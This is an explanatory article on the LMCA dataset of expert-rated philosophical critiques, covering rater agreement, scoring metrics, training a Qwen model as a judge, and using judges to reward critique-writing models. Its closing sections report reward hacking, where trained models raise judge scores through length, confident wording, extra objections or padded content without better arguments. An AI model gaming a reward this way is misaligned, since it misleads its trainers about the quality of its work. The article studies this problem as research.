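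A comparison on more of the dataset avoids some of these problems because it involves no group average. Oesterheld's ratings of 209 critiques had a loss of 0.139 against Emery Cooper's first ratings, while GPT-5's loss on the same critiques was 0.208. For Kastner the figures were 0.159 and 0.204, and for Nguyen 0.151 and 0.211. The experts were consistently closer to each other than the best model of 2025 was to any of them, though the gap was not large. Cooper and colleagues concluded that leading models were beginning to approach expert performance and that later versions of the dataset would need harder arguments and more double-checking.

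Before seeing anyone else's scores, Emery Cooper rechecked most of her test-set ratings with the best model judges' opinions available. The gap between her ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. The team's impression was that rechecking helped much more than the models' opinions did. If so, more than a third of the original gap came from errors she could notice alone, such as a missed reading or a careless estimate.

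Discussion then resolved nearly all the large disagreements, in the sense that any two raters ended up within 0.3 of each other. That is still a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1. Three disagreements stayed larger. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretation of the text implausible. The other two concerned the example of the two people without legs and the objection to compulsory ethnic mixing.

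The dispute over ethnic mixing was about whether the objection was "priced in", the rubric's term for a point that the position's author must already have considered. In the clearest case, a position recommends a policy because of one advantage, and the critique says only that the policy could have downsides. Anyone who favours a policy already knows that, so the critique gets 0 for strength. If the position had said that *any* policy with this advantage is worth pursuing, the same critique would be a real objection. Raters usually agree about such clear cases. They have more trouble when the objection is specific but familiar, because they must guess how much an imaginary author has thought about it.

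Differences of interpretation were the most common cause of disagreements that were hard to resolve. For example, one position is a blog post by Oesterheld about how to reason about one's own place in the world. The raters could not agree on whether it has one main conclusion or several, even though Oesterheld is on the team. The answer affects how central an attack on one of the post's opening assumptions is. Model-written critiques also sometimes make a good point, but what follows suggests that the model did not understand it, and raters disagree about how much credit the point deserves.

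The middle of the scale is also vague. When raters discussed the difference between 0.01 and 0.1 for strength, they usually found a definite reason for it. Between about 0.2 and 0.8, they sometimes found no reason for a gap of nearly 0.3. This limits how precisely anyone can train a model on the ratings, since the difference between 0.45 and 0.55 may carry no information about the argument.

### Crowd workers and debate judges

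Computer scientists in the field of computational argumentation have collected ratings of arguments for about a decade. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) is the early work most similar to LMCA. Three experts scored 320 arguments on 15 dimensions, which cover logic, persuasive effect and whether an argument helps to settle a dispute. An argument can be logical without being persuasive. The paper's example is an argument that execution violates everyone's right to life, including a murderer's. The logic seems sound and the wording is clear, but someone upset by a particular crime may reject the premise. LMCA's raters have a narrower task, which is mainly to judge how much a critique weakens a particular text.

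Later projects mostly replaced experts with crowds, who are cheaper and more numerous. IBM built several crowd-rated datasets around Project Debater, its system for debating people. For one, described in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019), Toledo, Gretz and colleagues collected about 6,300 arguments of 8 to 36 words each. Between 15 and 17 workers read each argument and said whether they would recommend it to a friend preparing a speech, regardless of their own view of the topic. For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues asked much the same question about 30,497 arguments, with ten workers rating each. One argument with the top score was that payday loans should be banned because "the interest rates are too high and trap people in debt".

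Individual workers hardly agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of workers averaged 0.1 in the smaller dataset and 0.12 in the larger. Carelessness does not explain this, because the workers in the larger study reached 0.83 when asked which side an argument supported. Averaging their votes helped somewhat. When Toledo and colleagues split the workers for an argument into two groups and compared the groups' average scores, the correlation was 0.53. A crowd's average can therefore be fairly stable even if any two members rarely agree, but it measures how many people would use the argument, which may have little to do with whether the argument is right.

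Agreement rose to 0.42 when workers compared two arguments on the same side of a question and chose the one most people would prefer. Many trainers rely on comparisons for this reason. Comparisons also avoid the vague middle of a rating scale. But the improvement is partly due to the study's design, because Toledo and colleagues only used pairs whose earlier scores differed by at least 0.2, so most pairs had a likely winner. Comparing every pair also becomes impractical in large collections, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of arguments.

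These agreement figures cannot be compared directly with LMCA's, because its rating loss does not correct for chance. Still, experts and crowds do seem to judge different things. *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) compared expert and crowd ratings of the same texts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, it found up to 0.53 for question-and-answer forums but only up to 0.21 for debate forums. In one example, a reader who missed the irony in an argument called the argument very weak, while another thought the irony made it highly effective. LMCA's raters would call this a difference of interpretation and could have cleared it up in a short conversation, which the crowd workers did not have.

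Crowds have also rated longer texts. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on 631 debate speeches averaging about 600 words. Fifteen people rated each speech on a five-point scale in response to a single statement, that it was a good opening speech for its side. Strong model judges ranked the speeches much as people did but scored machine-made ones far lower. A 72-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen gave speeches by the early language model GPT-2 an average of about 1.5, almost two points below the human average. One score per speech isn't enough to tell whether people were forgiving about weak arguments or simply liked the style. LMCA's separate scores would at least narrow that down.

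Professional judges have more expertise. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) contains transcripts of 32 competitive debates (256 speeches) and their official scores. The debaters had 15 minutes to prepare and no internet, so they argued mostly from principle, and the judges heard each speech in the context of the whole debate. This is close to what Cooper and colleagues want, and they adapted 18 of LMCA's positions from it. But the official judging manual tells judges to think like ordinary intelligent voters and to discount specialised ideas that a speaker has not explained. The scores therefore reflect how well a speech would persuade such a voter, whereas LMCA's ratings reflect whether a critique is right about the weak spot in a position, even if it takes a philosopher to see it. The scores also vary little, averaging about 80 on a scale from 50 to 100 with a standard deviation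 of 2.7, which makes it hard to separate good speeches from bad ones.

### Whose judgement the ratings record

LMCA's raters had far more time and expertise than a crowd, but a model that learned to match the dataset perfectly would largely have learned to match one rater, Emery Cooper. Comparing her with the other five raters shows that her judgments are not unusual within the group, but it cannot show whether the group's judgments are unusual. Those five wrote the rubric or learned it from the people who did, and they settled their differences by talking to each other.

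Many researchers would object to settling disagreements between raters at all. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* that several conflicting assessments of an argument can be valid at once, so averaging them or removing the outliers discards information. They reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found that only 24 kept the individual ratings. For 45 of the 103 datasets, the creators gave no information about the raters. For only five did they choose raters to balance backgrounds or views, and for three they excluded raters for disagreeing with the rest.

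LMCA is unusually open about its raters by the standards of that review. The team names them, keeps each person's ratings separate and preserves the scores from before the discussions. Most of the large disagreements were probably mistakes or misreadings rather than differences of perspective, because a second look or a conversation about what a sentence meant removed so many of them. The example of the two people without legs fits Romberg and colleagues' view better, because the raters understood each other and still disagreed. A larger and more varied group would probably have produced more cases of that kind, but further discussion among the existing six raters cannot show how many.

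Writing style may also bias the ratings. Raters did not see who wrote a critique, but they could often recognise model prose. In LMCA, the model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote are almost always strong. An expert who recognises a model's style may therefore expect a bad argument and rate it as one. A model judge could score well by learning to penalise the style without following the argument, and Cooper and colleagues suspect that this would not be difficult.

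Untrained judges seem to have the opposite bias. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a later experiment with the dataset, reports that among critiques the expert had scored at 0.1 or less, an open model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written ones but only 10% of the human-written ones. The model may have given higher scores to fluent and confident writing. The selection method may also be partly responsible, since a poor critique was more likely to enter LMCA if some model judge had overrated it.

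Many positions also have too few critiques to compare. In the 2025 version, only 279 of the 442 positions had at least two, and often all of a position's critiques were bad. A judge gains little credit for ranking one terrible critique above another, so these positions are a weak test of how well it can recognise a good one. Finally, most ratings come without a written explanation, so a trainer can teach a model what score the expert gave a critique, but seldom why.

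## Training a model to judge arguments

A model judge reads a position and a critique and returns a score, which its trainers want to match the expert's. To train the judge, they first need a way to measure how far its scores are from the expert's, but the obvious measures favour judges that give noncommittal scores.

### Why squared error favours a vague judge

The usual measure for numerical predictions is mean squared error. A trainer squares the gap between the judge's score and the expert's for each critique, then averages the results. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simplified case in which every critique deserves either 0 or 1, and a judge can tell which 80% of the time. If the judge always answers 0 or 1, it makes no error on 80% of the critiques and an error of 1 on the other 20%, so its mean squared error is 0.2. If it answers 0.17 and 0.83 instead, the figure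 is

0.8 × 0.17² + 0.2 × 0.83² ≈ 0.16.

The hedged answers put the critiques in the same order and contain no new information, yet the error is about a fifth lower.

Weak judges reduce their squared error the most by hedging. A judge that is right 60% of the time has an average error of 0.4 if it answers only 0 or 1, while a judge that always answers 0.5 has an error of 0.25. Answering 0 or 1 beats always answering 0.5 only for judges that are right more than 75% of the time. Training a weak judge to minimise squared error might therefore mostly teach it to answer near 0.5.

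The rating loss adds up absolute gaps instead of squaring them, and it has a different weakness when most critiques are bad. Suppose a position has ten critiques, nine that deserve 0 and one that deserves 1. One judge gives 0.15 to each bad critique and 1 to the good one, so its gaps add up to 1.35. Another judge gives 0 to all ten, so its gaps add up to 1, and it has the lower loss even though it missed the only good critique. Cooper and colleagues note that adding critiques that are easy to recognise as weak makes most natural measures less informative. Multiple-choice tests don't have this problem, because adding another correctly marked question can do no harm.

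### Counting the pairs a judge gets the wrong way round

The ranking error avoids these problems by using only the order of the judge's scores. It compares every pair of critiques of the same position. If the judge orders the pair as the expert does, the penalty is 0. If the judge reverses the order, the penalty is the gap between the expert's two scores. If the judge gives both critiques the same score, the penalty is half that gap. The ranking error averages the penalties for each position, then averages those results over all positions.

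For example, suppose an expert gives three critiques of one position 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and the judge gives them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

| Pair | Expert's scores | Judge's scores | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second critique | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.4 |
| First and third critique | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0 |
| Second and third critique | 0.5 and 0.1 | 0.7 and 0.2 | 0 |

The judge ranked one pair in the wrong order, so its ranking error is 0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13. A judge that guessed at random would reverse each pair half the time, for an average error of (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 2 / 3 ≈ 0.27. A judge that gave all three critiques the same score would also get 0.27, so giving everything a middling score is no better than guessing.

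Mistakes are weighted by the gap between the expert's scores, so small disagreements add little to the penalty. If the expert gave two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, reversing them adds only 0.02. Cooper and colleagues reason that such mistakes matter less, and they are also less sure that these are mistakes. That seems right, because their own raters found the middle of the scale vague.

The ranking error discards a lot of information. A judge could score every critique between 0.90 and 0.99 and still have a perfect ranking error, which is a problem if the trainer wants a score of 0.9 to mean that a critique is excellent. Positions with only one critique do not count. Because every position has equal weight, the single pair from a position with two critiques counts as much as all 45 pairs from a position with ten.

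The team's public leaderboard now uses a third measure, the LMCA score, which Epoch AI describes as the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100. Correlation does not change if a judge adds the same amount to every score or shrinks all its scores towards the middle by the same proportion, so the 80% judge would get the same result with 0 and 1 as with 0.17 and 0.83. However, the LMCA score mixes critiques of different positions, and higher is better, so the 2026 scores cannot be compared with the 2025 ranking errors.

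### How well models judged in 2025

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues tested about 40 models on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions. The models had no training on the dataset and received only a short prompt. This table shows some of the results.

| Judge | Ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
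| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 0.152 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Guessing gives an average error of half the gap between the expert's scores for two critiques of the same position, so that gap must average about 0.35. A model that got every pair backwards would have an error of 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 means that it reversed a bit less than a quarter of the pairs, counting clear-cut pairs more heavily. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.02, so the top few models are too close to separate, and GPT-4 may have been no better than chance.

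The models' reasoning modes hardly helped, which the team tentatively attributed to training on mathematics and code. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with its reasoning mode on (0.112) than off (0.098). But the team's prompt asked every model to think step by step before giving a rating, even with the reasoning mode off. The experiment therefore compared a little reasoning with a lot, and cannot show how the models would have done with none.

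*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* provides one direct check of whether newer models rate arguments more accurately when they reason first. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, had a ranking error of 0.0651 when it had to rate immediately and 0.0501 when it could reason first, a 23% reduction. For Qwen 3.6-27B, an open 27-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the error fell by only 8%, from 0.1082 to 0.0997.

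Reasoning seems to help the stronger model. This may be partly because the comparison was with no reasoning at all, but the newer model may also reason better about arguments. The size of Opus 4.8's improvement is uncertain because the evaluation was small and the post gives no margins of error. The team's August 2026 leaderboard results do not clarify how much reasoning helps, because Cooper and colleagues ran every model at its maximum effort setting.

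Results from independent work on model judges are just as mixed. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi studied judges of ordinary text quality and found that reasoning tends to make a judge more certain of one score, and that removing the reasoning often improved accuracy. A judge that commits to one score misses small differences between nearly equal answers.

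### Reading a rating from a single word

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LMCA's ratings to train Qwen 3.6-27B as a judge. The paper comes from the group that created the LMCA dataset, and no outside group has repeated the experiment.

The researchers had the model give its rating immediately, without writing out any reasoning. One reason was that a model picks its words partly at random, so it can reason its way to different scores for the same critique on different runs, and getting a stable score means averaging several runs. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) found the same instability in models that judge other kinds of text. Those models' scores also bunched near the top of the scale and often tied.

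The other reason is that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning needs examples of good reasoning to imitate. LMCA mostly lacks these, and they take an expert far more effort to write than a score. Reinforcement learning could avoid the need for examples by letting the model reason freely and rewarding it when its final score is close to the expert's. *J1* describes a similar method. It converts judging tasks, including ones on questions without a checkable answer, into a format where a program can verify the judge's decision, then trains judges with 8, 32 and 70 billion parameters to reason before deciding. The Qwen researchers did not try this approach.

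Their prompt asks the model to rate the critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The researchers read off the probability that the model gives to each of the ten digits as its next word, rescale these to add up to 1, and take the average digit, weighted by probability. Suppose that the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 to the digits 6, 7 and 8. Its rating is

0.1 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 = 7.2.

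For another critique, the probabilities might be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, which gives a rating of 6.8. The most likely digit is 7 for both critiques, so a judge that gave only that digit would rate them equally. The averages rank the first critique higher, and they come out the same every time. Wang and colleagues found that this kind of average beat the most likely score in every setting they tested.

### Choosing a target for training

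The ranking error is a good test of a judge, but it works poorly as a training signal. Training makes small changes to a model's parameters to reduce the error, but a tiny change in a judge's scores almost never changes the order of two critiques, so the error usually stays the same. The researchers needed another way to turn an expert's rating into a training signal.

The simplest method penalises the gap between the model's average digit and the expert's rating. This fails because very different beliefs can have the same average. If the expert's rating corresponds to 4.5 on the digit scale, a model that puts most of its probability on 4 and 5 can match it, but so can a model that puts half on 0 and half on 9. The second model gives equal odds to the critique being worthless and being perfect, yet training on the average alone would treat it as correct. Its rating is also fragile, since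 moving a tenth of the probability from 0 to 9 would raise it by 0.9.

Another simple method treats the expert's digit as the only right answer, as pretraining does with the next word. If the expert's digit is 8, the model's penalty then depends only on the probability it gave to 8, and is the same whether the rest went to 7, which is nearly right, or to 0.

The researchers instead spread the target over neighbouring digits in a bell curve centred on the expert's rating. If *r* is the expert's rating on the digit scale and σ is the width of the curve, the target probability for digit *k* is proportional to

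exp(−(*k* − *r*)² / 2σ²).

The penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ *q*ₖ ln *p*ₖ, where *q*ₖ is the target probability for digit *k* and *p*ₖ is the model's. As a made-up example, suppose the target for a rating of 4.5 puts 0.4 on each of 4 and 5 and 0.1 on each of 3 and 6. A model that matches this target has a penalty of about 1.19, the lowest possible. A model that puts 0.49 on each of 0 and 9 and 0.0025 on each other digit also has an average of 4.5, but its penalty is about 6.

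A spread-out target also suits the data because the expert's ratings are uncertain. If she gave a critique 0.5, she might well have given it 0.45 or 0.6 on another day, so the model should be penalized only slightly for a near miss. *Teaching Metric Distance* (2025) describes a similar method for other tasks in which a model outputs numbers, such as locating objects in images and controlling robots. It also covers reward models, which are closer to this use.

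The bell curve slightly compresses scores at the ends of the scale. There is no digit below 0, so the target for a worthless critique spreads only upwards and averages a little above 0. Similarly, the target for a perfect critique averages a little below 9. Even a model that matched its targets perfectly would show this compression, but it doesn't change the order of the critiques.

### Training on a few hundred critiques

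The researchers trained the model with a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small add-on that changes the model's behaviour. A model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each matrix *W* as it is and adds a correction, *UV*ᵀ, the product of two much thinner matrices. The rank is the number of columns in *U* and *V*, here 16. If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while *U* and *V* together have 131,072, less than 1% as many. *LoRA Without Regret*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, explains that updating every parameter seems wasteful because the datasets developers use to adapt a model are tiny compared with the model.

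The dataset was very small. The researchers divided it into training and test critiques in five different ways, and the one split for which the post gives a figure had 343 training critiques. They trained a fresh adapter on each split for three epochs, or three passes through the training critiques. For comparison, they had Claude Opus 4.8 and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the same test critiques three times each with full reasoning, and averaged the ratings.

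The trained model beat the original on all five splits. On average it closed about half of the gap to Opus 4.8, and it often matched Sonnet 4.5, even though it gave its rating without any reasoning. If training had no effect and the splits were independent, the chance of improvement on all five would be 1 in 32. The splits draw on the same pool of critiques, so the true chance is somewhat higher, but a lucky division of the data is still unlikely to explain the result.

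Three epochs were too few. On the fourth split, the researchers trained another adapter for twelve epochs. They held back a quarter of the training positions to monitor its progress, so this adapter trained on only 262 critiques.

| Fourth split | Ranking error, English critiques | Ranking error, Mandarin translations |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| After 3 epochs | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
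| After 12 epochs | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Longer training cut the original error by about half. By the twelfth epoch, the model could reproduce the expert's ratings of its training critiques almost perfectly, with the post's measure of fit rising from 0.20 after three epochs to 0.98. Its results on new data also improved, although a model that fits its training data this closely has often memorised it and gets worse on new data.

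The final figure of 0.0532 is close to the 0.0501 that Opus 4.8 got with reasoning in the small evaluation, but the two were measured on different sets of critiques. The longer run also covers only one of the five splits. In 2025 the margin of error was about 0.02 with 856 pairs, and a single test split has fewer. Comparing two versions of a model on the same critiques is more reliable than that margin suggests, because both are tested on the same hard cases. Even so, the other four splits could show a smaller gain from longer training.

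### Bad critiques that the model loved

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. On one test split, the researchers looked at the critiques the expert scored at 0.1 or less, which they call junk.

| Junk critiques | Number | Average score before training | Scored 0.9 or more before training | Scored 0.9 or more after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by models | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
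| Written by people | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model overrated bad critiques written by people nearly as much as those written by models, though it clearly scored the model-written ones higher. Critiques that deserved at most 0.1 got 0.62 on average if a person wrote them, and 0.10 more if a model did. *Quantitative LLM Judges* (2025) lists leniency among the known faults of model judges, along with scores that bunch together and agree poorly with people's.

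A drop in general leniency cannot explain why the ranking error fell, though. Subtracting 0.5 from every score would make the model less lenient without changing the order of any two critiques. To reduce the ranking error, training had to lower the scores of bad critiques relative to those of good ones.

The drop from 29% to 0% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the post does not report how often the trained model gives 0.9 or more to critiques that deserve it. A judge that never gave a score that high would also get 0%. After only three epochs, the model may only have learned to avoid extreme scores, and the bell-curve target also pulls high ratings down slightly. The ranking error is the better guide, because a judge cannot improve it just by making its scores less extreme.

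Telling a terrible critique from a decent one is useful, and the ranking error gives this skill a lot of weight because the expert's scores for the two are far apart. But a trainer improving a model that already writes decent critiques would need a judge that can tell good from excellent. This experiment offers much less evidence about that because of the concentration on junk.

### Whether the judge learned style or substance

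The researchers reworded the test critiques and also translated them into Mandarin to test whether the judge had only learned to mark down prose that sounds like a language model. If the judge had only learned which phrases go with low scores, its advantage should shrink or disappear when the phrases change.

The trained model still beat the original model on the rewritten critiques, and its rating of each critique barely changed. This rules out the idea that it had memorised the wording of bad critiques.

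The original model's ratings barely changed either, which complicates the explanation that fluent prose misled it. If it had overrated the junk because of particular phrases, rewriting should have changed its scores. The rewritten versions may have been just as fluent, or the junk may have been persuasive for another reason, such as making a bad point that sounds like a good one. LMCA's selection process favoured critiques of that kind, though the researchers consider this effect fairly weak here because nobody selected critiques for fooling Qwen in particular.

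The Mandarin results were less clear after three epochs, when the trained model did worse than the original on the translations in two of the five splits. But on the fourth split, its error on the translations fell to 0.0547 after twelve epochs, almost the same as in English. So most of what the model had learned from English critiques carried over to Mandarin, at least on that split. Before training, its error had been slightly lower on the translations than on the English originals (0.0980 against 0.1106). That would fit the idea that English phrasing misled it, but a difference that small could be chance.

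Neither test rules out cues that survive both rewriting and translation. Length is the most obvious one, since the LMCA team's own long critiques are strong. The number of separate points, the use of a worked example and the choice of topic would probably survive too. For example, the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument begin with the same sentence, but the one that finds the hidden "ought" in the right premise is several times longer because it explains why. A judge that always preferred the longer critique would rank them correctly without understanding the problem.

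A stricter test would use pairs of critiques with the same length, structure and author, where only one argument works. Human experts would have to write most of these pairs, because a rewriting tool cannot reliably break an argument without changing anything else.

### What a few hundred ratings can teach

The researchers conclude that models are "under-elicited" on conceptual reasoning, meaning that they have more ability than they normally show. The small size of the dataset supports this, since a few hundred scores without explanations could hardly teach a model moral philosophy or decision theory. Most of what the model needed must have come from its earlier training, and it probably learned from the scores how to use that knowledge when rating a critique.

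Some of the improvement may come from the model learning scoring rules that its prompt left out. The short prompt from the LMCA paper, which the researchers adapted for Qwen, omits the rubric's rules for interpreting positions. One of these rules gives a very low score to a critique that refutes only one of two equally plausible readings. A capable judge that hadn't been told this rule could sensibly give such a critique a middling score. A model could learn the rule from the ratings, which would lower its ranking error without improving its reasoning.

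A better prompt might achieve some of the same improvement without training. According to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, the LMCA team had already worked extensively on prompts that bring models' ratings closer to the experts'. In 2026 Cooper and colleagues reported that a model gives fairly accurate ratings of a new critique when its prompt includes the full rubric and a few rated critiques of the same position. The Qwen experiment did not compare the trained judge with a model given that kind of prompt, so it is hard to say how much of the judge's advantage comes from better judgement and how much from learning the rating rules.

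## Rewarding a model for the arguments it writes

If a judge rates critiques accurately, trainers can use its scores to reward a model for the critiques it writes. Cooper and colleagues described a way to score new critiques in the August 2026 post that introduced the Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), a weighted average of three tests of conceptual reasoning. For example, LMCA might have three critiques of a position, each with an expert's ratings. Model A writes a fourth critique. Model B then reads the position, the rubric, and the three earlier critiques with their ratings, and rates the fourth.

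The earlier ratings show model B how the expert applied the rubric to this position, for example which objections she treated as already accounted for. Cooper and colleagues give no figure for how accurate model B's ratings are, and the CRI does not yet include how well models write critiques. The method also works only if an expert has already rated some critiques of the position. The Qwen judge needs only the position and the critique, so a trainer could use it on any topic.

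### Turning scores into training

In the simplest method, a model writes several critiques of a position, the judge scores them, and trainers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring one, as if an expert had written it. If one in ten of the model's critiques is excellent, a set of eight contains at least one excellent critique 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

But picking the critique with the highest score also tends to pick one the judge has overrated. Before training, the Qwen judge gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the worthless critiques that models had written. If these errors were independent, a set of eight worthless critiques would contain at least one such score 94% of the time (1 − 0.71⁸). The real figure would be lower, because critiques by one model resemble each other and because LMCA's selection favoured critiques that judges overrate.

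Trainers can also use pairs of better and worse critiques. The usual method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. Let *d* be the rise in the log-probability of the better critique since then, minus the rise in that of the worse one. The penalty is ln(1 + *e*^(−β*d*)), where β is a constant the trainer chooses. The penalty starts at ln 2, about 0.69, and shrinks as *d* grows. Trainers could take such pairs straight from the expert ratings without a judge, but LMCA has few positions with both good and bad critiques.

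Both methods can work from one fixed batch of critiques. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new critiques after every update, so it keeps learning from its current attempts. It also gets thousands of chances to discover what the judge overrates.

### One update on one position

Suppose the model writes four critiques of the position that approval voting lets people vote honestly without thinking tactically. The judge scores them, and the trainer subtracts the average of the other three scores from each one. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used the same subtraction with eight answers at a time.

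| Critique | Judge's score | Average of the other three | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives an example of a voter who has to think tactically | 0.7 | 0.30 | +0.40 |
| Says that "approval" has no clear standard | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Says that the ballots take longer to count | 0.3 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| Says that the position ignores the complexity of democracy | 0.2 | 0.47 | −0.27 |

Training then moves the parameters in the direction Σ *A*ᵢ ∇ ln *p*ᵢ, where *A*ᵢ is the push for critique *i*, *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gives to its text, and ∇ ln *p*ᵢ is the change in the parameters that raises this probability fastest. The first critique becomes slightly more likely and the last two slightly less likely. The model uses the same parameters for every position, so it may also become more likely to give concrete examples when it criticises other positions. But each critique gets only one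 score, so the update also reinforces any false remark in the first critique.

If the judge had added 0.2 to every score, the pushes would be the same, so a judge that is too generous to every critique by the same amount does no harm here. Mistakes in ranking matter much more. Suppose the judge gives the fourth critique 0.9 because its prose sounds confident. The pushes become +0.17, −0.23, −0.37 and +0.43, so the update now reinforces the emptiest critique most and the good one less than half as much as before. One such mistake changes little, because trainers make each update small and often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the effect adds up if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

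### What happened in similar experiments

As of August 2026, the Qwen judge's developers had not yet trained a model against it. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this a natural next step and predicts that reward hacking would be a major challenge. Nobody seems to have published the experiment since, so the evidence comes from related tasks.

The closest in subject is by Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan the best first experiment for a proposed alignment research project, using about 300 proposals. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 played the part of a human expert whose time is scarce. (Benton works at Anthropic and also co-wrote the post that introduced the CRI, so this is not independent work.)

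Training directly on Opus's scores raised them by 18 points, but this took on the order of 100,000 scores, far more than human experts could give. Ye and Benton then had Haiku grade its own plans using the same instructions. Opus's scores rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred updates. At their peak, they had risen by 39% of the 18 points. When a weaker model, Qwen3-8B, graded its own short stories, it achieved only 8% of the possible gain.

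Some of their results are directly relevant to the CRI protocol. They gave the grader a few expert-graded examples for each task, roughly what model B receives. This achieved around 35% of the possible gain on the stories and none on the research plans. A prompt that works well for measuring critiques may therefore produce a poor reward, at least when the grader is no stronger than the model in training.

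De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that their self-graded model became more decisive without judging better, and they also recorded how its writing changed. They had used a logic solver to confirm that no action could satisfy both conflicting duties in any of the 156 dilemmas, which came from novels. The model argued each dilemma from five ethical theories. When it compared two answers, they counted the pair as a tie if swapping the order changed the winner.

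The trained model used many more words like "must" and "should" and fewer like "because" and "even if". Of the stylistic features that changed consistently, half were significantly linked to the reward, and 82% of those moved in the direction the reward favoured. A second run on invented dilemmas produced most of the same changes, so the style seems to come more from the judge's preferences than from the novels. The model also became a less reliable judge. After training, it left 47.3% of pairs of human-written arguments undecided, up from 33.5% before, mostly because its choice depended on which argument came first.

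Researchers have had a clearer signal for training models to critique computer code. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded a critic for how well a second, fixed model corrected its code after reading the feedback. Xi, Huang and colleagues, in *Critique-RL*, also paired a critic with a model that produces the answers, to avoid relying on example critiques from a stronger model. A critic of code gets little reward for sounding clever, because the revised program either works or doesn't. A trainer could have a model revise a philosophical position after reading a critique, but would still need a judge to decide whether the revision was better.

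### How scores rise without better arguments

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise is random variation from one rating to the next. Bias is a steady preference for something other than quality, such as length, flattery or claims that the answer is good. Reward hacking then means that the average bias in the ratings of the model's answers rises during training. A trainer cannot fix the problem by asking the same judge ten times, because averaging shrinks the noise but does not change the bias.

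Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, independently of the Redwood team. Each question had its own rubric, a weighted checklist of what a good answer should contain. A judge model marked each item as met or unmet, and the reward was the share of the total weight that the answer earned. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' marks.

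Every 25 updates, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the model's newly earned credit that all three checkers rejected. With the weak judge, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, though its reward kept rising.

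The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a requirement, credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted a statement on the right topic in place of the specific point. Judges of philosophical critiques can make all three mistakes, and even LMCA's human raters sometimes read a good point into a vague critique. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that take a long, spelled-out argument to refute, because it is hard to mistake an empty critique for such an argument.

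A more accurate judge did not solve the whole problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three checkers compare the medical model trained with the strong judge against the original model. With the rubric, the checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without it, they preferred the original's on 78.4%. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should include and under 9% to things it should avoid, so the model could raise its score by adding material. This would explain the results, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights.

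LMCA's rubric has a similar gap, though the team wrote it for measurement and never proposed it as a reward. Failed arguments do not lower the product of centrality and strength, so a critique with one correct argument and nine wrong ones should score about the same on it as a critique with only the correct one. This is a sensible way to measure the damage to a position, but as a reward it would encourage a model to raise every objection it can. If each objection has an independent 20% chance of succeeding, a critique with five objections has a 67% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.8⁵).

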